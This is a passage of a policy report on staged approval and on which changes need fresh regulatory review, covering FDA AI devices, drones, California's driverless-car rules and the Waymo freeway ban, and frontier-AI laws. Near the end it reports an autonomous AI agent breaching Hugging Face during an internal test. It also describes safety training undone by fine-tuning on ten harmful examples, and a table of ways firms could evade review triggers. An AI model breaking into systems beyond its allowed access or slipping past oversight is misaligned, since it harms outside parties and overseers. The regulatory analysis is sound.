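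The company then wants to offer the software for children, whose bones have growth plates. These bands of cartilage look like gaps on an X-ray, and software could mistake them for fractures. Even if a retrained version did as well on children as on adults, the company would need a new application, because the FDA did not authorise the device for children. A planned change must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, within its indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients. The FDA thinks most changes to the indications would be too hard to assess in advance. However, a plan can cover better performance for a group already included, such as older adults.

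The company must keep to the method in its plan as well as the change. If it replaced its three radiologists with one, it would no longer be following its protocol and would probably need a new application, even for the adult version. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction.

A plan can also stop small losses from adding up. If each yearly version were allowed to be 2 percentage points worse than the last, the wrist software could fall from 94 to 84 per cent in five years. The fixed minimum of 92 per cent prevents this. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer of patient monitors similarly compares each new version with the original device.

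Companies have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original, and its makers checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular patient groups.

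Such plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found them in 28 of the 168 devices with AI that the FDA authorised that year, or 16.7 per cent. The median review took 162 days, so a plan could save a company about five months on each later change. Use may have grown since, because the FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024. It issued the current version, with the same title and three parts, in August 2025.

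Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out that a manufacturer may build its device on another company's model and not control when that model changes. The manufacturer cannot promise to test changes it doesn't know about. The FDA asked for comments on this and related problems in August 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists draft guidance on generative AI among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

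### What a stage has to reveal

A stage is informative only if it is long enough for failures to appear. The target for the drone company's suburban service is less than one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours. If a first stage lasts 1,000 hours without a loss of control, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one in 333 hours. To show that it meets the target, the company would need 30,000 hours without a loss. Twenty drones flying five hours a day would reach that in 300 days. Those hours also have to include winter storms and school holidays if the full service will operate in them.

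The regulator and the company should agree beforehand on what result is good enough. Otherwise the company can explain away each failure as a special case, or stop counting after a lucky month. But some safe companies will fail a strict test. If the regulator allows no losses of control in 30,000 hours, a company five times safer than the target still has about a 45 per cent chance of failing. If the regulator allows one loss, the test must run for about 47,000 hours to give the same confidence, but the safer company's chance of failing drops to about 25 per cent.

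The count means little if the operator decides what to report. A pilot who regains control after four seconds may not call it a loss of control, especially if approval for the next stage depends on the count. The authority could define the event in advance and have the drones send flight records directly to the authority. It can also use reports from people who have less to lose from reporting an event. In the United States, for example, hospitals must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer any death that a medical device may have caused.

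The people exposed must be able to bear the failures from which the regulator learns. A stage long enough to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a danger through at least one failure will produce about three on average, if nobody stops it after the first. Three drones descending by parachute into gardens may be acceptable, but three deaths would not be, so a regulator should choose a warning sign that comes well before serious harm.

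Engineers can learn faster by comparing predictions with measurements than by waiting for failures. In a reactor at low power, they measure how strongly each control rod slows the reaction and compare the result with their model's prediction. A large difference shows that the model is wrong, even though nothing has gone wrong in the reactor. The drone company could do the same by predicting how far a drone drifts under its parachute and then measuring the drift over an empty field.

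### Taking permission back

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty when approving generative AI devices in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). This trade makes sense only if the agency can act quickly on what the monitoring reveals.

A regulator needs the legal power to stop an operation while it investigates, before proving that anyone broke a rule. ONR can direct a nuclear licensee not to continue with an activity, and the licensee may resume only with its formal consent. It is also useful for a regulator to be able to narrow a permission, as California did when it barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from freeways but let its cars keep driving on city streets. Withdrawal must also be technically possible. The FDA suggests that device makers consider whether they could return every device to an earlier version of its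 software.

Even a regulator with these powers may hesitate to use them. By the time the drone company's record looks worrying, it may have bought 200 drones and hired staff, and some customers may have given up their cars. Withdrawing approval would then harm people who rely on the service, and the regulator would have to admit that it may have been wrong to approve it. A company that expects the regulator to hesitate has a reason to grow as fast as it can. The regulator can reduce the pressure not to withdraw approval by capping the first stage at, say, 20 drones.

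Withdrawing an approval can take years. In 2011 the FDA approved the drug Makena to prevent premature births, based on early evidence and on condition that the manufacturer complete a larger trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the approval did not end until April 2023.

An expiry date changes who benefits from delay. If a permission has no end date, the company keeps operating while the authority collects evidence of danger and defends a decision to withdraw it. If the permission lapses after a year unless the authority renews it, the company has a reason to submit good evidence early, but a slow authority could shut down a safe service. To prevent this, American law generally keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force if its holder applied for renewal in time. The Indian Point 2 reactor near New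 York City ran under that rule for about five years after its licence's 2013 expiry date. The rule protects operators, but it also removes much of their reason to want a quick decision.

Automatic limits act faster. Suppose that after two losses of control over the suburb in one month, the drone company must serve only the villages until it has explained both events to the authority. A fleet that flies 3,000 hours a month and loses control on average once in 10,000 hours would trigger this limit by chance about once every 27 months. At five times that rate of loss, it would have a 44 per cent chance of triggering the limit in any month. An occasional false alarm is tolerable because the company can keep serving the villages. However, the company has a strong reason to hide the second event, so the rule depends on records that the company cannot filter.

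### When the first failure is too many

Approval in stages fails when the first failure could be a catastrophe. Regulators cannot, for example, wait for several meltdowns to measure how often a reactor has one. Low-power tests help because engineers can check their predictions while there is little heat in the fuel, but even this depends on the reactor's design. The Chernobyl reactor was running at only about 6 per cent of full power during a test in 1986 when it went out of control and exploded. Reactors of that type were particularly unstable at low power, and the fuel in this one had already accumulated a large amount of radioactive material.

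Starting with a small stage is safer only if its effects stay contained or can be reversed. In 1935 Australian scientists released about 2,400 young cane toads in Queensland, hoping they would eat the beetles that damaged sugar cane. The toads bred and spread across northern Australia, where they poison native predators, and reversing the decision to release them could not remove them.

Other harms appear too late for a stage to reveal them. Doctors began prescribing the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women in the 1940s, but researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971. A one-year trial would not have revealed this harm, however many women took part.

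For operations like these, the safety case has to justify the first stage without evidence from its results. The company can still test components separately, run simulations and release information to outside critics. If it proceeds in stages, the most important hold point comes before the first irreversible step.

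## Driverless cars: California's rule and the Waymo freeway case

Staged approval suits driverless taxis better than new reactors because a company can return its cars to city streets within a day if they perform badly on freeways. Since April 2026, California has also required an updated safety case before a driverless taxi company extends its service. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The state barred its driverless cars from all freeways one day short of a year after that launch.

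### Seven changes that need approval

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permit that lets a company carry the public in driverless cars. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new regulations, a company that already has a permit must apply again before it:

1. changes the level of automation, for example from a car that sometimes asks a human to take over to one that never does
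2. drives on a new type of road
3. raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
4. enters a new geographic area
5. removes a restriction on conditions, such as fog or snow
6. adds a new make or model of vehicle
7. changes the days or hours of operation

The company may not deploy cars with any of these changes until the DMV approves the application. A move from city streets to freeways always falls under the second item and often under the third.

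The DMV measures an increase in speed from the speed on the permit, so a company cannot avoid applying by going from 35 to 65 miles per hour in three steps of 10. But it can go from 50 to 65 without applying, although a car at 65 has 69 per cent more kinetic energy in a crash than one at 50.

The list omits two important kinds of change. A company can add any number of cars of an approved model, and it can rewrite its driving software as long as the new version does none of the seven things listed.

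### What the company has to show

With its application, the company submits a "comprehensive description" of its updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation. The description has to cover five areas. The last column gives an example of what each could involve when a company moves to freeways:

| Area | What it covers | A question about freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | Parts that fail | If the main computer fails at 65 miles per hour, can the car still reach the shoulder? |
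| Safety of the intended function | Dangers that arise when every part works as designed | Does the car recognise a lane that workers have closed with cones? |
| AI safety | Risks specific to machine learning | Does the software cope with closures unlike those in its training data? |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks and false commands | Could an intruder make the car stop in a fast lane? |
| Operational safety | Staff, maintenance and procedures | Can remote staff help quickly enough at freeway speed? |

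The company must follow relevant standards in each area, but it chooses them and explains its choice, because the DMV believes no single standard covers automated driving. Leveson objected to this freedom because a reviewer may not be an expert in the kind of argument the company picks. The DMV may consult outside experts, whose contracts require them to keep the company's secrets. The $3,275 application fee would pay for very little of an expert's time, so thorough review depends on other funds.

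The company must also have driven at least 25,000 miles autonomously on public roads throughout the new operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. A first permit for an ordinary car requires 50,000 miles. A test driver may sit behind the wheel for all 25,000 miles, and the requirement is the same whether the company adds one suburb or every freeway in the state. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a crash excludes only very high crash rates.

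A heavy-truck company needs 250,000 miles for an extension and may drive up to 200,000 of them outside California. The DMV then has to decide whether the other state's roads are similar enough in type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings for the miles to count. It doesn't have to make that judgement about a taxi company's earlier city miles, because the regulations require new miles in the new conditions.

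The DMV approves the application if the tests satisfy it that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of an accident, death or injury. The previous standard was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, points out that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk". Two reviewers in California could therefore agree on every estimate in a safety case and still disagree about whether to approve the service. Britain's draft principles, by contrast, name a careful and competent driver as the comparison.

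### What the DMV dropped

The California DMV published the first draft of its rule in April 2025 and revised it twice after comments from companies and others. The draft required a company to send the DMV a modified safety case within 10 business days of any "material" change to the core safety information. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* reports that commenters objected that nobody could tell which changes were material, and that documenting each one would be a burden. The DMV agreed and removed the requirement. A company now describes its safety case when it submits an application or when the DMV asks.

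The word "material" is vague, but British offshore regulators use it too and publish examples to guide operators. California could have done the same. Instead, the DMV's copy of a safety case can go out of date between applications, and staff who do not know the software has changed have no reason to ask for a new one.

The DMV also decided that it did not need all the supporting evidence, which "may be highly technical and voluminous". The company describes how its evidence supports the argument, and the DMV can request more. This reduces paperwork, but problems can go unnoticed, much as the Nimrod's open hazards did. For example, a reviewer may read that the company tested its cars in construction zones without seeing how many zones there were or what the cars did.

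The DMV removed an eighth item from the list of changes that need approval because it feared that the item would delay useful work, such as a quick software update that helps firefighters switch off the automated system.

Companies no longer have to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automated system stops driving during a test. They argued that test drivers often take over for routine reasons, so the count is a poor measure of safety. The DMV now wants reports of takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the system. That should produce a more useful number, but it may leave out some driving errors. If the system steers toward a line of cones without detecting a problem and the test driver takes over, the company might argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

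The draft also omitted the ban on deploying a change before approval, a mistake the DMV later corrected. The earlier rules already included this ban, so Waymo had needed permission for its freeway service too.

### How Waymo got permission for freeways

Two state agencies had to agree, and by March 2024 both had approved driverless service that included freeways, at up to 65 miles per hour, in parts of Los Angeles and on the peninsula south of San Francisco.

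Under its earlier rules, the DMV asked for a summary of the company's testing in the intended conditions, with the number of test miles, the methods, and the cause of each serious collision. The company also certified that it was satisfied its vehicles were safe. If it had published an assessment of its approach to safety, it sent the DMV a copy, but it did not have to submit a safety case.

The second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates paid rides and reviews a plan for protecting passengers. The DMV later approved a much larger area for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. Waymo asked the commission to accept an updated plan for that area in *Advice Letter 0004*. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) granted the request on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

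Waymo carried only its own employees on freeways for more than a year, although it had permission to do more. It then opened freeway rides to some customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, with more to follow gradually, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The company also worked out procedures with the California and Arizona highway patrols, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway* reported. This process resembled staged approval, but Waymo set the stages and decided when it had passed them.

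### Closed lanes

In April and May 2026 Waymo's cars several times failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways in California and Arizona. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, whose car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to update their software. *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of freeway rides on 29 July. In September the company added freeways in Austin, Texas.

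The correction did not work well enough. Waymo later told the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about eight more cars that had entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. After entering a closed lane, a car could continue at high speed.

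Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* describes the two incidents that drew most attention. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive the same day, but three days later three more entered a closed lane.

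On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. A DMV spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the service posed an "imminent hazard" to construction workers and others, and that the new incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar incidents on 18 May. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other cities too. It still tests on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

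Two days later Waymo filed a recall for the closed lanes and another for a fault at intersections. Each covers all 4,488 of its cars, according to a 30 November report (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed lanes. Its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways (TecnoAndroid, *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*).

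The DMV chose a fairly narrow penalty by restricting only freeways, and Waymo went on providing more than half a million trips a week on city streets. The DMV's new regulations let it reduce a company's fleet, area, road types or hours, or require a person in the car. They also let it immediately suspend any car under an open federal recall for its automated driving system, and by late November Waymo's entire fleet was under such a recall.

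### Why freeways are a different test

Waymo's software had practice with cones, police and road works from city driving, but on a freeway there is much less time to correct a mistake. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff when the software cannot interpret a scene, and that any delay matters much more at speed. If an answer takes three seconds, a car travels about 34 metres at 25 miles per hour and about 94 metres at 70 miles per hour, which may be most of the distance between the first cone and the first worker.

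When a driverless car can't handle a situation on a city street, it can usually stop where it is and wait. If it stops in a freeway lane, the next driver may hit it at 65 miles per hour. A fallback that made the baseline safety case convincing can therefore become a hazard when the service is extended to freeways.

### How a good average can hide a bad fault

Waymo has a strong safety record overall. By its own figures, which TecnoAndroid reports, its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* adds the newspaper's own finding, from federal data, that the company's crash rate per mile is falling. (Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025, because it put many more of them on the road.)

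A regulator can't tell from any of this whether the cars recognise a closed freeway lane. According to Waymo, the 11 cars that entered one in October and November hit nobody, so a count of serious crashes doesn't include them. A safety record based on injuries reflects this kind of fault only after it has hurt someone. Road workers on foot are in the most danger, and a single car at freeway speed could kill several of them.

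City miles can also hide the freeway results. Suppose a company's cars drive 98 million miles on streets, where human drivers would cause 98 injury crashes, and 2 million miles on freeways, where human drivers would cause 1. The cars cause 17 on the streets. If they cause none on freeways, they have 83 per cent fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would. If they cause 2, twice as many as human drivers would, they still have 81 per cent fewer overall. The difference is easy to miss in the average, and with so few freeway crashes it would be hard to distinguish from luck even in a separate count. The regulator needs separate results for the new kind of road, and needs to count incursions as well as injuries.

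The incursions do not prove that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on freeways. Human drivers also crash into road works, and nearly 900 people die in work zones in the United States each year. A fair comparison would require a count of how often human drivers enter closed lanes, and most of those who do so without hitting anything are missing from the statistics. The regulator did not need that comparison to act, because the company had tried to correct a specific fault and it kept recurring near people who had not chosen to take the risk.

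### Would an updated safety case have found the fault?

Waymo's freeway service began before the 2026 regulations, so its failure does not directly test them. The regulations require a safety case as part of an application, and a company that already had permission to operate on freeways did not have to write a new safety case when the rules changed. We can still estimate what the new process would have added.

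Under California's current regulations, Waymo would have had to address construction zones in its application. An applicant must list common conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably, such as construction zones, and explain how the cars react when they encounter them. Excluding freeway construction from the service would not have been enough, because a car can avoid a closure only if it recognises the closure or receives information about it.

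A sound argument would therefore need to claim that the car recognises closures, whether cones, patrol cars or work vehicles mark them; that the company receives notice of planned closures and reroutes its cars; and that a car that still enters a closed lane slows down and leaves safely. A reviewer who asked about the last claim might have exposed the problem, since the recall filing suggests that a car could keep driving normally in a closed lane. But a reviewer who read only a description of the evidence might have accepted a statement that the cars handle construction zones.

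The required 25,000 test miles would probably not have revealed that Waymo's cars could enter closed freeway lanes. If the cars drove 2 million freeway miles during the five weeks in which eight of them entered closed lanes, that would be one incursion every 250,000 miles. The 2 million is only an illustration, because Waymo has not published the distance with the recall. At that rate, a company driving 25,000 miles would have about a 1 in 10 chance of seeing even one incursion, and would need about 750,000 miles for a 95 per cent chance. It would learn far more from a few hundred deliberate approaches to closed lanes, by day and by night, with different markings. The regulations do not prevent such testing, but the mileage requirement does not encourage it.

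The largest gap concerns corrections. Waymo changed its software after the incidents in May and its limits on 6 November, and neither step would count as one of the seven changes. The same may have happened with school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after several incidents in which a car passed a stopped school bus with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed it.

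To return to California's freeways, Waymo must satisfy the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Under the regulations, the company submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV lifts the restriction if satisfied. The regulations do not specify an updated safety case or a minimum number of test miles. On paper, a company returning to freeways after failing there could therefore face a lighter requirement than one that has never tried them.

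The DMV can close this gap without a new rule, because it can ask for the safety case at any time through a request for information. Two attempts to correct the fault have already failed in service, so it would be sensible for the DMV to ask for the safety case and for an explanation of why Waymo thought each attempt would work and what has changed in its reasoning since. The DMV could also agree with Waymo beforehand on how many incursions, over how many miles, would end the next attempt.

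### Type approval in Europe

European countries rely more on type approval, in which an authority approves a design before the manufacturer may sell it. Most of the technical rules come from a forum under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

The forum extended its first regulation on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 157, in stages. From January 2021 it covered systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 60 kilometres per hour on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists, which in effect meant traffic jams on motorways. An amendment raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour and allowed lane changes from January 2023. A manufacturer whose system had qualified under the old limit still had to show that the system met the requirements for the higher speed.

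In January 2026 a UNECE working party approved a much broader draft regulation on automated driving and sent it to the forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system and assesses its safety case. The driving system must also pass tests on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must monitor it in service and report what it finds. California asks for many of the same things, but the draft also requires an audit of the organisation responsible for finding and correcting future faults.

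The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 and amended them in 2026. The original version covered only small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 of one type a year. Such a cap limits the harm from an undiscovered fault. It also limits growth in the number of vehicles, which is not among California's seven changes. Vehicle approval does not allow a company to run a taxi service wherever it likes, because national and local authorities still control traffic and transport services in their areas.

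Under European type approval, a manufacturer must tell the authority about any change to the details in its approval file. The authority decides whether the change needs new tests or inspections, and if it does, the manufacturer must obtain a formal "extension" of the approval. California instead publishes a list, which companies can read for themselves but which leaves out most software updates. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to check whether each software update affects a system that an authority has approved, and to go back to the authority if it does. A change in how a car reacts to a closed motorway lane should qualify. But the manufacturer makes the first judgement, which is the same weakness as in the American nuclear rules.

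### Federal tests in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards instead of seeking type approval. NHTSA later checks some vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. Since 2017 NHTSA has invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which describe their approach to topics such as crash protection and cybersecurity. NHTSA does not approve these assessments.

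In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which an outside assessor would examine a company's safety case. The federal government has since preferred objective tests of behaviour, and NHTSA plans tests of driving competency. This preference is consistent with the legal requirement that federal vehicle standards be "stated in objective terms", so that any competent laboratory can repeat a test and get the same result. A safety case does not fit that requirement well, because whether it succeeds depends partly on who reads it.

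Objective tests would help with closed lanes. An examiner could place cones across a lane, send the car towards them at 65 miles per hour and see what it does. Every company would face the same test, and the result would not depend on how well the company wrote its safety case.

The other recall of November 2026 shows what such a test can miss. On 8 May a Waymo car recognised a police officer's signal to stop at an intersection, and stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its view. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off, although the officer had not waved it on, and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the traffic. The car would have passed a simple test of whether it obeys a stop signal. To catch the fault, testers had to think of checking whether it still obeys the signal after other vehicles block its view of the officer.

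A hazard analysis for a safety case is meant to identify such questions, and a standard test is a good way to check the answer once a question has been identified. An authority could require both and add a test to its standard set each time an incident reveals a new problem. Waymo completed its update for this fault on 6 November, six months after the crash. A shared test could reveal the same fault in another company's cars before passengers encounter it.

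### What the industry and its critics want

The industry has accepted California's new rules with little apparent difficulty. Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said they offer companies a "clear, workable path" to test and deploy, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies had already persuaded the DMV to drop some of the reports they considered most burdensome.

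Their best argument against going further is that delay does harm. If Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do, anyone who cannot get one and drives instead is in more danger. A service that avoids freeways is also slow for long trips and airport trips, so some customers will stop using it. This argument is strong for city streets, but on freeways it assumes the point in dispute, because the overall crash figure does not establish how safe the cars are there.

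The California Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, has demanded that the state go further and revoke Waymo's licence, citing a "growing list of red flags", according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. The union has jobs to protect, but its list also includes problems off the freeways. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

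Revoking the licence would take the cars off city streets, where their injury record is good, partly because of a fault on freeways. If regulators should not let a good city record excuse a dangerous freeway service, they should not shut down the city service for failures on freeways either. The faults involving school buses and floods are different because they appeared in ordinary street driving. The floods were in Georgia and Texas, where California's DMV has no authority, but Waymo's cars also drive on city streets in California. The DMV therefore has reason to re-examine how they drive there. The duty to report material changes, which the DMV dropped, would have given it a regular occasion to do so.

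## Which changes to an AI system would need a new approval

California could list seven changes because a driverless taxi does one job, and regulators can specify in its permit the roads, speeds and hours in which it may operate. Within days of a general-purpose AI model's release, customers use it for many jobs, such as writing letters, checking contracts, tutoring children and operating other software. A regulator who wants a safety case before each extension must first decide what the approved scope was.

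### One release, many uses

Developers mostly define a model's scope through terms of use that ban some activities, such as making weapons, and allow nearly everything else. A customer can put the model to a new use by writing a paragraph of instructions, connect it to a database the same afternoon and offer the result to the public. The model stays the same, and the customer usually has no reason to ask the developer first.

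The developer can see some of this in its records, but they may not show whether a question about chest pain came from a nurse, a patient or a novelist. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), customers can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they use it.

A regulator could define the scope of an approval by what the model can do, what it connects to, or the uses it is offered for. The developer controls the first, while customers often control the other two.

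### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | How a regulator could detect it | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Greater capability | Standard tests of each version; records of the computing power that went into training | Spread the gain over many small updates, or use methods that need little computing |
| Access to tools or critical systems | Connection records at the developer and at the hospital or power company | Give the model a web browser, which can reach almost anything, instead of a named connection |
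| More autonomy | The number of actions between human approvals | Employ someone who approves everything |
| A new sector or user group | Advertisements, contracts and samples of conversations | Sell hospitals a "general assistant" with a notice that it does not give medical advice |
| Larger scale | Counts of users, conversations or actions | Divide the service among resellers |
| Use in the developer's own research | Inspectors inside the company; records of computing | Describe the work as testing |

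Lawmakers often use computing power as a proxy for capability because companies already record how much they use. But a small amount of computing can change a model a great deal. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

Direct tests of capability are better, as long as the regulator compares each version with the last one it approved. Suppose a rise of 5 points on a test of hacking skill triggers a new application. If the regulator compared each version only with the one before it, a developer could add 24 points in six updates of 4 points each without applying.

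If an increase in autonomy triggers a new approval, the regulator has to measure what the human reviewer really does. Someone who approves 600 actions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, and may soon stop reading them. The regulator could insert a few wrong actions and count how many the reviewer rejects.

Access to critical systems is probably the easiest trigger to enforce, because someone has to grant it deliberately. Software can't change a prescription until the hospital gives it an account with that permission, which leaves both the hospital and the supplier with a record. This trigger is weaker if the model has a general-purpose web browser, so the regulator should check which accounts the model can use as well as which tools it has.

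A developer's use of a system in its own research is the hardest use to detect from outside, since there is no release, customer or advertisement, but it can still harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a shutdown. The Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered this breach.

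### Europe: a new purpose can make the customer responsible

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. For systems, much depends on the "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

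The EU AI Act's main safety requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as emergency patient triage, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessment. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in much the same way.

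For most uses on the list, the Act requires the provider to carry out and document its own assessment, but does not require an authority's prior approval. Many medical devices, however, need approval from an independent certification body before sale.

The Act also covers customers: a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, even if it did not ask the original developer. The developer must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly stated, for example in its terms, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Even then, it must give companies that build on its model some basic documentation.

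Amendments in 2026 postponed these rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to sell early and then avoid improvements that would count as significant changes.

### The European code for models

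The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the largest models have extra duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice.

A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, which is close to a safety case with stated limits, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

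The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe a change has seriously weakened the explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to more tools, more computing power for each answer, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the update before offering the change to customers. For its most capable models, the developer also generally sends an updated report every six months.

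The code therefore requires the developer to assess and document a change before making it, but not to wait for approval. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The code has good triggers for changes that the developer makes, but a hospital's new use of a model may trigger an update only when the developer learns about it.

A customer who retrains a model rarely takes over these duties, because under the Commission's guidelines this normally happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Retraining on Qi's ten examples would use far less.

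### California: a report, on the company's own definition

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The developer can publish the report and release the model at the same time, without waiting for approval.

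The law requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, but does not itself define "substantially modified". This is more flexible than a list of changes, but one company might report a change that another makes without reporting. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

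Other states are following. Tam writes in *United States* that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus, among American states and abroad, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. Such a framework describes how a company manages risk in general, so it can stay the same when the company extends a model to a new use.

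### Three proposals in Congress

No federal law yet requires approval for a frontier model. The accord that the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

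| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 4 December 2026 | In the House since July; its co-author has revised it | Newly introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Who examines the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What happens before release | The developer publishes a report | The developer must obtain approval | Evaluators test the model, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

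The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model, as California already does. California does not define a substantial modification, but the House text defines it as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers retrain the model, and adding a feature.

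This definition has two weaknesses. A developer has to judge whether a change needs a risk assessment to know whether the rule applies. The definition also mentions how the developer deploys the model but not what the model can do, so it might miss an update that made a model much better at hacking without adding a feature. A new under secretary could correct both weaknesses in the detailed criteria, which the bill would allow 180 days to write.

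The bill would require the very largest developers to hire an independent, government-licensed organisation to assess them, including their internal use of models, at least every six months. The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weaker than ALARP because a developer that expects large benefits could pass without taking a cheap precaution.

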